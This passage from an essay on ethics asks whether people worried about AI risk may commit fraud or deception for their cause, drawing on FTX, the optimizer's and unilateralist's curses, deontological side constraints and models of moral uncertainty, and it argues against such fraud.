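FTX also suggests that short AI timelines protect a thief from the consequences of theft less than they seem to. Bankman-Fried co-founded FTX in 2019, and it was bankrupt by November 2022. The FTX Future Fund, which gave away his money, stopped work the same week. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead and colleagues (2022) wrote that they could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about the integrity of the business that had funded them.

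Beyond the money lost, talented people may decide not to join a field they associate with fraud, and officials may stop listening to its warnings. Will MacAskill wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that some of the goodwill towards the company had come from its association with ideas he had spent his career promoting. "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed," he added. Someone who uses a movement's reputation to commit fraud puts that reputation at risk without asking the other people who depend on it.

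Imitators add to the harm done by the original act. The philosopher J. L. Mackie, whose objections to case-by-case calculation are listed in *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism*, warned that people can misuse even a correct decision as a precedent. For example, someone who thinks advanced AI will cure most diseases can reuse an argument for fraud to justify stealing to speed up AI.

One commenter leaned towards thinking that the FTX fraud had positive expected value, but admitted that half an hour's research could easily change their mind. An estimate that uncertain is a poor basis for any decision, and a worse one when someone chose the act because its estimate was high.

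### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an altruist compares ten plans, all of which are really worth 0. The errors in her estimates are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so she is as likely to underrate a plan as to overrate it. But she will carry out whichever plan looks best, and the highest of ten such estimates averages 1.54, so her chosen plan will on average be worth 1.54 less than she expected.

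*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name. The expected disappointment is 0.85 with three plans and about 2 with thirty, so searching longer for a clever plan makes the winning plan's estimate less trustworthy. The curse weakens when one plan is truly better than the others. If three plans have true values one standard deviation apart, the altruist picks the best one 73 per cent of the time, and her expected disappointment is 0.54. The 2006 paper gave that last figure as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader found an error in their simulation.

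Good data reduce the problem but do not remove it. Companies often test changes to their products in randomized trials and adopt those that seem to work. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the estimated effects of the changes they launch are often too high.

The curse can also lead people to choose the wrong option, as a reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* showed with ten boxes of gold coins. One box was labelled 50, and its label was exact. The labels on the other nine ranged from 36 to 60 and could be wrong by up to 19 coins either way. All nine held 45 coins, so someone who trusted the labels would have taken the box marked 60 and got 45 coins instead of 50.

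Estimates of how much good a fraud would do are less reliable than estimates for honest fundraising. Honest fundraising has a long public record, while nobody has good data on how often a secret fraud helps a cause. The estimates for fraud are probably also too high on average, because it is easy to count the money and forget the lost trust.

### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with what was known beforehand. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, recalls that he and his colleagues published the same kind of correction a year after them. In the simplest version, where the true values and the errors both follow a bell curve, the corrected estimate is:

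(τ² × V + σ² × m) / (τ² + σ²)

Here V is the original estimate and σ² is the variance of its error. Before looking at the plan, the altruist expects plans of its kind to be worth m on average, with a variance of τ². If m is 0 and the two variances are equal, the corrected estimate is half the original. Suppose the altruist compares ten such plans, with m equal to 0 and both variances equal to 1. On average, the plan with the highest estimate is estimated to be worth 2.18 but is actually worth 1.09, so halving the estimate removes the bias exactly.

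This correction, called shrinkage, can change which plan ranks first. Suppose the true values of plans in general have mean m = 0 and variance τ² = 4. An honest appeal has an estimate of 4 with an error variance of 1, and a fraud has an estimate of 10 with an error variance of 36. The corrected values are 3.2 for the appeal and 1 for the fraud.

The fraud still comes out above zero, because pulling a positive estimate towards zero cannot make it negative. A person with no honest alternative would therefore go ahead. The sign changes only if she starts from the belief that frauds usually do harm. If she sets m at −5 for frauds, the corrected value falls to −3.5. Much therefore depends on m, which nobody can measure well. The known frauds are mainly those that came to light, which probably harmed their causes more than frauds that stayed secret. But the known cases are bad enough, and the reasons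 to expect harm strong enough, that an m well below zero is reasonable.

The other inputs can be wrong too. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that the correction is too small when the assumed spread of true values is too wide. If all ten plans are really worth 0 but the altruist assumes τ² is 1, she cuts the winner's estimate only from 1.54 to 0.77.

### The unilateralist's curse

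Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a related problem that arises when several people can each act without the others' agreement. Suppose ten people could each carry out an act whose true value to the world is −1. All of them want only the common good, and they judge the act independently, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each has a 16 per cent chance of overrating the act enough to think it worth doing. The chance that at least one of them does it is:

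1 − F(−V)ᴺ = 1 − 0.841¹⁰ = 82%

V is now the act's true value, N is the number of people, and F(x) is the probability that an error is below x. With four people, the chance is already about 50 per cent. None of them has to be selfish or unusually careless, because the most optimistic one in effect decides for everyone.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

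Many people want more money for AI safety, and some of them handle other people's money. If one of them steals it for the cause, she is likely to be among those who overrate the benefits of doing so most, which is the unilateralist's curse. She has probably also compared several schemes and picked the one that looked best, so her estimate is subject to the optimizer's curse too.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy:

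- **Sharing information.** People who could act pool their evidence and reasoning before deciding. This may be slow, and they may still disagree afterwards.
- **Adjusting one's own estimate.** Each person asks what the act would be worth if she were the most optimistic of the group. In one version of the model, where true values average 0 and have the same variance as the errors, two people should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four only if it exceeds 1. With that threshold, the chance that any of the four carries out an act worth −1 falls from 50 to 9 per cent. They would still carry out an act worth +1 about 94 per cent of the time.
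- **Deferring to the group.** Each person keeps her own opinion but follows the law, an established custom or a majority vote. If ten people vote on the act worth −1, the chance of a majority in favour is about 0.2 per cent. Where a vote is impossible, a person can imagine one and follow the result she expects.

The earlier working paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, also recommends building institutions that make such situations less common.

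Someone planning a fraud can't consult widely without revealing it, but she can still defer to the law or ask herself how other people who care about AI safety would vote on the plan.

The main objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. They reply that successful dissenters may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that people in the past may have been so deferential that the curse helped to offset their deference. They also suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted Ellsberg to leak. Including outsiders would do little to justify fraud,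 since they would include the people about to lose their savings.

### Self-serving bias and corrupted hardware

The errors described so far are mostly random, but people also lean towards conclusions that suit them. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked students to negotiate a settlement in a lawsuit, based on a real case in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver. Some students learned which side they were on before they read the evidence, and others only afterwards. The students also predicted what the judge had awarded, and were paid for accuracy. When they knew their side first, the two sides' predictions were further apart, each in its own favour, and 28 per cent of negotiations failed, compared with 6 per cent in the other group.

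The students had read the same evidence and had a financial reason to judge it accurately. A lawsuit between strangers is very different from a fraud committed for a cause, but a person deciding whether to steal is like the students who knew their side before they read the evidence. She already knows that the money would give her power and praise, and perhaps save her company.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, made a broader argument in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, published on 14 October 2008. He suggested that people evolved to seize power while sincerely believing that they were doing it for the group, because this behaviour left their ancestors with more descendants whether or not the group gained. He called this running on "corrupted hardware". If he is right, the feeling that it would be righteous to take power is weak evidence that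 doing so would help anyone else.

His remedy is a rule that applies even when an exception looks justified. Nobody should cheat to gain power, even to benefit the group, because the group is better off if everyone follows this rule. He warned against limiting the rule to cases where cheating only seems to benefit the group, because a cheat will answer that her cheating really does.

Yudkowsky also considered a thought experiment in which killing one person is certain to save five. A human could reply that no human can ever be certain of that. He admitted that this reply seemed like a dodge, and that people can face such choices. He thought the tendency to be corrupted by power was a biological adaptation, so he didn't think the rule should bind a well-designed AI that made accurate estimates. One reader objected that corrupted humans would be programming the AI.

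The evolutionary story is speculative, and a bias could also make people too cautious. Yudkowsky accepted that creatures who overestimated the harm they did to others would need the opposite rule. But his practical advice doesn't depend on evolution, only on the assumption that people who feel sure they have found a justified exception are often wrong. The bargaining experiment gives some independent reason to expect this when they stand to gain.

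### Whether the answer is to calculate better

A defender of expected value can accept all of this and reply that a person who forgets lost trust or ignores the optimizer's curse has miscalculated. Richard Chappell takes this view and adds that a prudent utilitarian should no more think of violating someone's rights than a careful driver thinks of swerving into oncoming traffic. In *The abusability objection* (2023), he also questions whether the danger of mistaken appeals to the greater good counts against utilitarianism at all.

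This seems right as a defence of the theory, since a theory can be true even if people misapply it. But Schliesser (2022) complains in *A rant on FTX, William MacAskill, and Utilitarianism* that utilitarians blame the person and fail to examine when their tool is likely to make its users dangerous. A method that works only when people correct for their own biases will often fail, because the people with the strongest biases are the least likely to correct for them.

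Correcting an estimate also requires new judgements. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* pointed out that the adjusted figures are only another set of estimates, and that it isn't obvious which starting beliefs to use. A person who wants to commit the fraud can base m on brilliant, well-intentioned founders rather than on fraudsters. The correction is more reliable if someone with nothing to gain makes these judgements.

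### When the harmful act still comes out ahead

Correcting a calculation for likely errors does not always favour keeping the rule. Suppose a woman is hiding a family from a murderous secret police, and an officer asks whether anyone else is in the house. She should lie. She knows what will happen if she tells the truth, lies of this kind have a good record, she gains nothing for herself, and almost any impartial person would agree with her. None of these conditions holds for a fraud committed to fund AI safety.

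The hardest cases are claims of astronomical benefit. With the earlier figures for fraud (m = −5, τ² = 4 and σ² = 36), any claim above 45 still has a positive value after correction. A critic can reply that bigger claims usually have bigger errors. If the standard deviation of the error equals the claim, a claim of 10 is corrected to −4.4, and a claim of a hundred million to almost exactly −5.

But this reply assumes that acts of this kind almost never have a true value far from −5. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone will reject this assumption, because she believes some acts really could be worth a hundred million lives. If she gives her calculation even one chance in a thousand of being right, the fraud saves 100,000 lives in expectation. Ordinary harms as bad as a thousand deaths would reduce that figure by only about 1%.

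As with the institute director's theft, only a possible harm on the same scale can offset that benefit. If the fraud has one chance in a thousand of saving a hundred million lives and two chances in a thousand of setting back AI safety enough to cause a hundred million deaths, the expected result is a net loss of 100,000 lives. If the two probabilities are swapped, it is a net gain of 100,000. The record of exposed frauds gives her some reason to think the harm is more likely, but a small bias in favour of her own plan is enough to reverse the answer.

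## Side constraints when the stakes are extinction

Someone who treats the ban on stealing as a side constraint doesn't have to work out whether a fraud is more likely to save a hundred million lives or to cause as many deaths. The term "side constraint" comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Theories with side constraints belong to deontology, the main rival of consequentialism.

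### Constraints and goals

Suppose a campaigner could tell one lie that would stop an AI company from telling ten. If her goal is to minimize the number of lies, she should tell it. If she treats lying as a serious harm to be weighed against the benefit, she should tell it whenever the benefit is larger, and with extinction at stake the benefit will nearly always look larger. If "don't lie" is her rule of thumb, she should follow it until she has good enough evidence that this lie would help. If she treats "don't lie" as a side constraint, she should look for an honest way to stop the company, and if she can't find one, she should let the company lie.

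Nozick used the phrase "utilitarianism of rights" for views whose goal is to reduce rights violations. Course notes from Pomona College explain his objection with a sheriff who could save several innocent people by killing another. Nozick thinks the sheriff may not do it. The sheriff also faces no conflict of duties, because he may save the others by permissible means but has no duty to save them. The notes quote Nozick as holding that "there is no justified sacrifice of some of us for others".

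### Breaking a constraint to prevent more breaches

*Paradox of Deontology* (Hurley, 2013) describes someone who could harm one person and thereby stop two other people from each committing the same wrong. Most people think she must not do it. But if the wrong is so serious, it seems odd to forbid the one act that would make it rarer.

One reply is that each of us has a personal duty not to kill, which is different from a duty to minimize killings. Similarly, a parent has a duty to look after her own children, and may not neglect them so that two other parents will look after theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) notes that many people find this view self-absorbed, since it seems to let us avoid doing wrong ourselves while the world gets much worse.

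Some deontologists deny that wrongs add up. They argue that when two people each suffer a wrong, nobody suffers both, so there is no larger wrong that could justify committing a third. But by the same reasoning, harms to different people would not add up either, and there would be no reason to save five people rather than one. This view is especially hard to accept for anyone worried about AI, because it implies that the death of everyone would be no worse than a single death.

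Frances Kamm's reply focuses on the victim. If people could permissibly kill one person to prevent two killings, then they could permissibly kill anyone, including the two, when that would prevent more killings. A constraint gives each person a protected status, which she keeps even when a murderer violates it. This explains why the owners of stolen money have a complaint whatever the thief's cause. It is less clear why that status should matter more than the lives at stake, particularly when everyone could die.

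### Absolute bans and thresholds

Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". An absolutist takes this literally and would refuse to break a constraint even to prevent extinction. Nozick largely avoided the question of whether his constraints were absolute. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticizes his discussion for sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". The fact that each person has her own life to lead may show that harming her for other people's gain is hard to justify, but it doesn't show that such harm can never be justified.

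Many deontologists therefore prefer what Rawling, in *Deontology*, calls threshold constraints, which forbid an act only until enough is at stake. Someone might hold that it is wrong to torture an innocent person to save two lives but permissible to do so to save a thousand. The threshold can be the same for every wrong or rise with the seriousness of the wrong, so that it takes more to justify killing than lying.

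Nobody has a good explanation of why the threshold should be a thousand lives rather than 900 or 2,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a strange result near the threshold. If killing an innocent person becomes permissible once it would save a thousand lives, and 999 people are in danger, someone could make the killing permissible by putting one more person in danger. The encyclopedia adds that a threshold that rises with the seriousness of the wrong may recommend the same acts as a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to the agent's own conduct. Cook argues that threshold views are genuinely deontological because they still put constraints first. Below the threshold, saving 900 lives does nothing to justify the act, whereas a consequentialist would count all 900.

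### How small probabilities cross the threshold

In AI risk, probability-weighted future lives can cross almost any threshold. On Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, cutting extinction risk by one in a million saves 10¹⁰ lives in expectation, ten million times a threshold of a thousand lives. A cut of one in ten trillion would reach that threshold, and a cut of one in ten million would reach a threshold of a billion. If lesser wrongs have lower thresholds, the bans on lying and fraud stop applying before the ban on killing does. A threshold deontologist who counts lives this way will act much like a naive maximizer.

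She could restrict what counts towards the threshold, for example by counting only people who are already alive. With about eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves about 8,000 lives in expectation. That meets a threshold of a thousand lives but not one of a million, which would take a cut of about one in 8,000. Ignoring future people altogether is also hard to defend, since someone who buries a bomb timed to explode in 200 years wrongs people who aren't born yet. It is more plausible that people who would otherwise never exist have no claim on a stranger's savings.

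She could also require that an act be more likely than not to prevent the catastrophe before it can cross the threshold. This excludes one-in-a-million chances however many lives are at stake. But a small difference in probability can then decide whether an act is justified, because a 49 per cent chance of saving everyone wouldn't justify a theft that a 51 per cent chance would. The result also depends on what counts as one act. A schemer could bundle a thousand frauds, each cutting the risk by 0.06 percentage points, into a single plan that cuts it by 60 points.

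Requiring the danger to be imminent would bring the rule closer to ordinary self-defence. Imminence matters there mainly because it shows that the threat is real and that there is no time to call the police. When both are clear without imminence, the requirement seems to serve no purpose. A hostage whose captor will kill her on Friday may fight back on Tuesday if that is her only chance. Even with the requirement, someone who expects to lose control of AI within months will say that the danger is already imminent.

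A requirement of necessity does more to rule out fraud. It permits a violation only if no permissible act would do nearly as well, and a person who wants money for AI safety research can ask donors for it. She may answer that adding stolen money to the donations would fund more research, but that shows only that the theft would be useful, not that it is necessary.

Each of these limits has gaps, but together they work fairly well. Lying to the secret police about a hidden family meets all of them, while the institute director's theft meets none. The theft would cut extinction risk by 10⁻⁸, which would save about 80 living people in expectation, and it would almost certainly prevent nothing. The danger isn't imminent, and the director has honest alternatives.

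### A one per cent chance of causing a death

The examples so far mostly involve certain harm to the victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* asks how someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person should judge an act with a tiny risk of killing one. If every such risk broke the constraint, driving would always be wrong. Barrington's *Deontological decision theory* (2022) observes that absolutist theories can guide risky choices if people ignore small enough chances of breaching a duty.

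MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) show in *The Paralysis Argument* that a single probability cut-off is inadequate. Suppose the cut-off is 2 per cent, and pressing a button would bring you a modest benefit but has slightly less than a 2 per cent chance of killing one person. Just before you press it, you learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people instead. You clearly need to reconsider, although the probability is still below the cut-off.

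Small risks also add up. With a cut-off of 5 per cent, someone could act against two attackers who each had a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, even though the chance that at least one was innocent would be nearly 8 per cent. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that constraints protect individual people, so we should assess the risk to each person separately. That is reasonable for the two attackers, but it fails for AI. If launching a system had a 4 per cent chance of killing everyone, each person's risk would be below the cut-off, so on this view the launch would violate nobody's rights.

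Lazar's *In dubious battle* argues against a cut-off modelled on the criminal law's "reasonable doubt". MacAskill and Mogensen adopt his alternative, which scores outcomes by the strength of the moral reasons for and against them and weights the scores by probability. If causing a death counts as much as failing to prevent a thousand, a 1 per cent chance of causing one counts as much as failing to prevent ten. Taking that risk would be permissible to save eleven people for certain, but not to save nine. This method handles everyday risks sensibly, but it turns the constraint back into a heavily weighted consideration that 10⁸ expected lives would easily outweigh, so it needs the same limits as a threshold does.

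An AI system with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone alive would cause 80 million deaths in expectation. Drivers impose far smaller risks, mostly on people who also benefit from roads and have some say in traffic laws. A constraint against imposing serious risks without consent can therefore permit driving but forbid a company from launching such a system. It would not forbid AI development in general, since many systems have no realistic way of killing people on that scale.

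The company may say that a rival would launch the system anyway. MacAskill and Mogensen describe an arms trader who could sell weapons to a brutal dictator and knows he will otherwise buy them from a competitor. They think she should refuse, even though her refusal protects nobody. If they are right, the rival's plans don't by themselves exempt the company from the constraint.

### The paralysis argument

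MacAskill and Mogensen's main argument is that a strong distinction between doing and allowing harm would forbid nearly everything people do. Their first example is a drive to the supermarket, which slightly delays other drivers. If one of those drivers conceives a child later that day, a delay of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of about 200 million sperm fertilizes the egg, so the couple have a different child. Everything that child and its descendants do, including causing or avoiding car accidents, then depends partly on the drive. They estimate that an act probably alters a conception if it affects the timing of 700,000 days in other people's lives. A single drive may affect fewer, but it still has a significant chance of altering a conception. If it does, it may cause many deaths over the centuries and prevent about as many.

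Most deontologists think the reasons against causing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it or the reasons to provide an equal benefit. This explains why a rescuer may not drive over one person on a narrow path to reach five whom the tide is about to drown. Now suppose that causing a death counts ten times as much as preventing one, and that a drive to fetch some milk will eventually cause 1,000 deaths and prevent 1,000. The drive's remote effects then have a score of 1,000 − 10,000 = −9,000, and the milk can't make up for that. If the driver stays at home, similar numbers of people will die and survive, but she will only have allowed the deaths. On this weighting, she should therefore do as little as possible.

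MacAskill and Mogensen compare ordinary life to rolling a pair of magic dice. Each roll earns the roller a dollar and either saves a life or kills someone. On standard deontological views, nobody should roll the dice, but every trip to the supermarket seems to be the same kind of gamble.

They treat this conclusion as absurd and think deontologists have to give something up. They favour accepting that people should devote their lives to improving the very long-term future, for example by reducing extinction risk, because only benefits on that scale could compensate for the harms. Work on AI risk would then be one of the few permissible careers. *Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* objects that this response fails by its own logic, because anything that makes a long future more likely also makes a long future full of suffering more likely. If harm counts ten times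 as much as benefit, preventing extinction is permissible only if it adds over ten times as much probability to good futures as to equally bad ones. In Pettigrew's example it adds a hundred times as much, so preventing extinction is permissible. But if harm counted more than a hundred times as much as benefit, preventing extinction would be wrong, and so would honest AI safety research.

The same essay points out that if remote effects make it wrong to drive, they also make it wrong to have a child, which few deontologists believe. It suggests that the mistake may lie in what counts as causing harm. Suppose you cut off a driver who happens to be on his way to rob a bank. The robbery happens a few minutes later and goes somewhat differently, but you haven't harmed the people in the bank. Similarly, the shopper affects which child a couple have, but they would have had a child anyway, and that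 child would also have harmed and benefited other people.

Another reply relies on the doctrine of double effect, which forbids people to intend harm, either as an end or as a means, but sometimes allows them to cause harm they merely foresee. The shopper doesn't intend any of the distant deaths. *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) considers this a promising but limited defence, because the rescuer on the narrow path doesn't intend to kill anyone either. Most deontologists want a further principle that forbids him to drive on.

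Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, proposes one. She argues that doing harm is worse than allowing it only when the behaviour increases someone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand. The rescuer greatly increases the risk to the person on the path. The shopper is as likely to save any particular future person as to kill them, so the extra restriction doesn't apply to her trip.

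MacAskill and Mogensen anticipate this kind of reply by imagining an ambulance whose AI will run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. If everyone in town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, the ambulance can lower everyone's risk of death, yet they think it would be wrong for the town to use it. Some people will share that intuition, but it seems much weaker than the conviction that going shopping is permissible, so Unruh's view still looks better.

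Her view also distinguishes dangerous AI from everyday activity. A developer could argue that advanced AI will cure so many diseases that it lowers people's overall risk of early death. That might be true for someone old or seriously ill, but it is much less likely for a healthy child in a rich country, whose chance of dying in the next ten years is well below 1 per cent. A launch with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone would increase that child's risk, so the constraint would apply.

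### Constraints compatible with urgent work on AI risk

If a constraint gives way once enough lives are at stake, and every expected future life counts, then it permits fraud. A strong ban on causing harm may forbid even honest research if it covers every remote effect. An absolute ban on fraud, deceit and violence avoids both problems, but it also forbids lying to the secret police.

A more plausible constraint forbids people to take others' property, deceive them or attack them as a means to a good end. It also forbids imposing serious new risks on others without their consent. A violation is permissible only when it would probably prevent a catastrophe that threatens living people and nothing otherwise permissible would do nearly as well. Defence against someone who is about to kill needs separate treatment, because the attacker has no right to continue. The constraint restricts the means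 people may use, however much they care about the outcome. It still allows them to believe that AI risk is the most urgent problem in the world, spend a career on it, give away most of their income, publish alarming results or campaign for strict laws.

This version of the constraint would forbid a fraud with a 10 per cent chance of preventing the deaths of eight billion people, even though the fraud would save 800 million lives in expectation. Someone who can't accept that could lower the required probability to 5 per cent. The institute director's theft would still be wrong, since its chance of preventing extinction is one in a hundred million.

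## Moral uncertainty and the moral parliament

Many people find the case for side constraints plausible but aren't sure of it. The head of an AI company might think that utilitarianism is probably true, give a theory with constraints a 30 per cent chance, and still have to decide whether to race in secret to build advanced AI, misleading regulators and the public. Even if she knew exactly what each choice would lead to, she wouldn't know which was right, because her uncertainty is moral rather than factual. Some philosophers argue that moral uncertainty favours moderation, because the best act by one theory may be a grave wrong by another, and there is often an alternative that is nearly the best by both.

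*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) illustrates this with Susan, a doctor who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. The whole vial would give the woman a welfare level of 50 or the chimpanzee a level of 100, and splitting it would leave each at 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzee's welfare counts fully and that it doesn't count at all. If she gives the whole vial to the woman, she risks losing half of the good she could have done, and if she gives it to the chimpanzee, she risks losing all of it. If she splits the drug, she loses only one or two units on either view. Splitting seems sensible, even though she is certain that it isn't the best act.

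If Susan followed whichever theory seemed most likely, she would never split the drug. The result of that rule also depends on how finely people divide theories. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes someone who is 90 per cent confident in utilitarianism but divides that confidence equally among ten versions of it. Each version gets 9 per cent, so if she gives egoism the remaining 10 per cent, she would follow egoism under this rule.

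### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and Ord propose treating doubt about morality like doubt about facts. The choiceworthiness of an act, according to a theory, is the strength of the reasons for doing it. The expected choiceworthiness of an act A is:

EC(A) = Σ C(T) × W(A, T)

C(T) is the person's credence in theory T, or how likely she thinks it is to be true. W(A, T) is how choiceworthy act A is if T is true. The sum runs over all the theories she takes seriously, and she should choose the act with the highest total.

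Suppose the head of the AI company has these credences and scores:

| Theory | Credence | Racing in secret | Open development with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 0.6 | 100 | 90 |
| A constraint-based theory | 0.3 | −50 | 10 |
| A theory centred on present people | 0.1 | −20 | 5 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 43 | 57.5 |

She should develop openly, even though she thinks utilitarianism, which favours secrecy, is probably true. Openness scores 10 points lower than secrecy under utilitarianism, but 60 and 25 points higher under the other two theories.

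If both utilitarian scores are multiplied by ten, secrecy gets 0.6 × 1,000 − 15 − 2 = 583 and openness gets 0.6 × 900 + 3 + 0.5 = 543.5, so she should race in secret. Her credences and each theory's ranking of the options haven't changed. The answer changes once the utilitarian scores are about 3.4 times the original ones, so she needs a way to compare the size of a utilitarian point with that of a point on another theory's scale.

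### Comparing theories

Riedener (2019), in *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons*, asks how anyone could compare a total utilitarian's reasons to create new people with the reasons to benefit an existing person on a view on which only people who exist anyway matter. Some comparisons are easy. MacAskill and Ord imagine a version of utilitarianism that counts everybody except Richard Nixon. It agrees with the ordinary version about the value of everyone else's welfare, so the two theories share a scale. But comparing total and average utilitarianism may be impossible, and MacAskill and Ord recommend their method only where theories are comparable.

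Even with a clear common scale, a theory that someone almost completely rejects can determine her choice. If a theory lets people break a constraint to save 10,000 lives but not fewer, MacAskill and Ord suggest that it treats the wrong as about as bad as failing to save 10,000 people. Suppose the company head is 99.9 per cent confident in such a theory, and it gives no weight to people who don't yet exist. She gives the remaining 0.1 per cent to total utilitarianism, on which secrecy would save a hundred million future lives in expectation. Weighted by her confidence, the utilitarian case for secrecy comes to 100,000 lives and the constraint against it to less than 10,000, so maximizing expected value favours secrecy.

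Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, or swamping. It can also favour constraints. In another of MacAskill and Ord's cases, Doug can save ten lives by telling a slightly harmful lie. He is 99 per cent confident in utilitarianism and has 1 per cent credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. If "absolutely" means infinitely, that 1 per cent outweighs the ten lives. But he should also give some credence to a theory on which letting those people die is infinitely wrong, and then the sum is undefined.

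MacAskill and Ord reply that uncertainty about facts raises the same difficulty, since there is some chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good afterlife, and nobody has a satisfactory answer to that either. They also suggest that an absolute ban on lying may rank lying as worse than letting people die without implying how much worse. Doug could then use a voting rule that needs only rankings. This would help him, but not someone whose utilitarian scores are enormous yet finite.

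Another method is to rescale each theory's scores so that all the theories have equal influence. If each theory's scores run from 0 for its worst available option to 1 for its best, multiplying the original utilitarian scores by ten has no effect. But with only two options, this turns the decision into a vote weighted by credence, and secrecy wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Suppose the company could also build nothing, which scores zero in the original units under every theory. After rescaling, openness gets 0.94, secrecy 0.6 and building nothing 0.33. Adding an option that ranks below openness under all three theories has reversed the choice between openness and secrecy.

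Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, object to results like this. If a grantmaker is choosing among three good proposals, adding a terrible fourth shouldn't change which of the three she picks. When setting the scales, we could instead ignore any option that some other option beats according to every theory. This removes the problem, and the method again selects secrecy.

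### Newberry and Ord's parliament

Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. Each moral theory has delegates in an imaginary assembly, in proportion to a person's credence in the theory. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the person does what they decide. A theory's influence depends only on how many delegates it has, so it doesn't gain influence by treating everything as extremely important.

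Newberry and Ord tentatively favour proportional-chances voting, in which an option with 60 per cent of the votes has a 60 per cent chance of winning. This gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with small minorities. But an actual lottery would sometimes select an option that hardly anyone supported. Newberry and Ord avoid this by supposing that the imaginary delegates bargain in the belief that there will be a lottery, when the option with the most votes actually wins.

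Newberry and Ord test the idea on a diner choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of her hundred delegates care only about human welfare and want the pie. The other sixty strongly oppose it, and ten of those also strongly oppose the clams. Few delegates would choose the curry first, but none strongly opposes it, so Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to agree on it.

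For the AI company, there would be 60 utilitarian delegates, 30 for the constraint-based theory and 10 for the theory centred on present people. If they all voted for their favourite option, the utilitarians would expect 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 96 points from the lottery. They would refuse to agree to openness alone, because it would give them only 90. The other two groups would expect −26 and −10 from the lottery, so they have good reason to offer the utilitarians something in return for openness. They might propose open development with somewhat looser limits, which would score 97, 2 and 1 for the three groups, more than each expects from the lottery. Or they might promise the utilitarians their votes on another question. If the delegates found no such deal, secrecy would win by 60 votes to 40.

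Newberry and Ord also argue that maximizing expected choiceworthiness is bad at finding compromises. Suppose one theory scores three options at 10, 1 and 5, and another scores them at 1, 10 and 5. Whatever credence a person gives each theory, the first or second option has an expected choiceworthiness of at least 5.5, so the third, at 5, never wins. Delegates in a moral parliament might well settle on the third, because each of the others scores only 1 under one of the theories.

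### Bargaining without a vote

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave out the voting and use a standard model of bargaining by the mathematician John Nash. Its main extra ingredient is a disagreement point, which gives the score each theory would receive if the bargaining failed. An option is a candidate only if no theory scores it below that point. The model chooses the candidate with the highest value of:

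N(A) = Π (W(A, T) − d(T))^C(T)

Here d(T) is theory T's score at the disagreement point, so the expression in brackets is what T gains from an agreement. The formula raises each gain to the power of the person's credence in the theory and multiplies the results.

Suppose the company builds nothing if the theories fail to agree, so d is zero for all of them. Secrecy scores −50 and −20 under two of the theories, which rules it out. Openness gives 90^0.6 × 10^0.3 × 5^0.1, or about 35. Multiplying the utilitarian scores by ten raises this to about 139, but secrecy still scores below zero under the other two theories, so the model selects openness on both scales. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also allow lotteries between options, but here even a small chance of secrecy would lower the product.

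The zeros are crucial to this result, because other disagreement points lead to other choices:

| Disagreement point | Utilitarian | Constraint-based | Present people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Openness |
| The worse option by each theory | 90 | −50 | −20 | A 60% chance of secrecy |
| A lottery over each theory's favourite, weighted by credence | 96 | −26 | −10 | A 60% chance of secrecy |
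| A rival builds it first | 85 | −100 | −100 | Secrecy |

In the last row, the utilitarian theory loses little if bargaining fails, because on that theory the future is nearly as good whoever builds the technology. On the other two theories, the rival's success is so bad that secrecy is worth accepting to avoid it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss several natural disagreement points, including the ones in the second and third rows, and find none uniquely compelling. Bargaining among theories is only a metaphor, so there may be no fact about what would happen if it failed.

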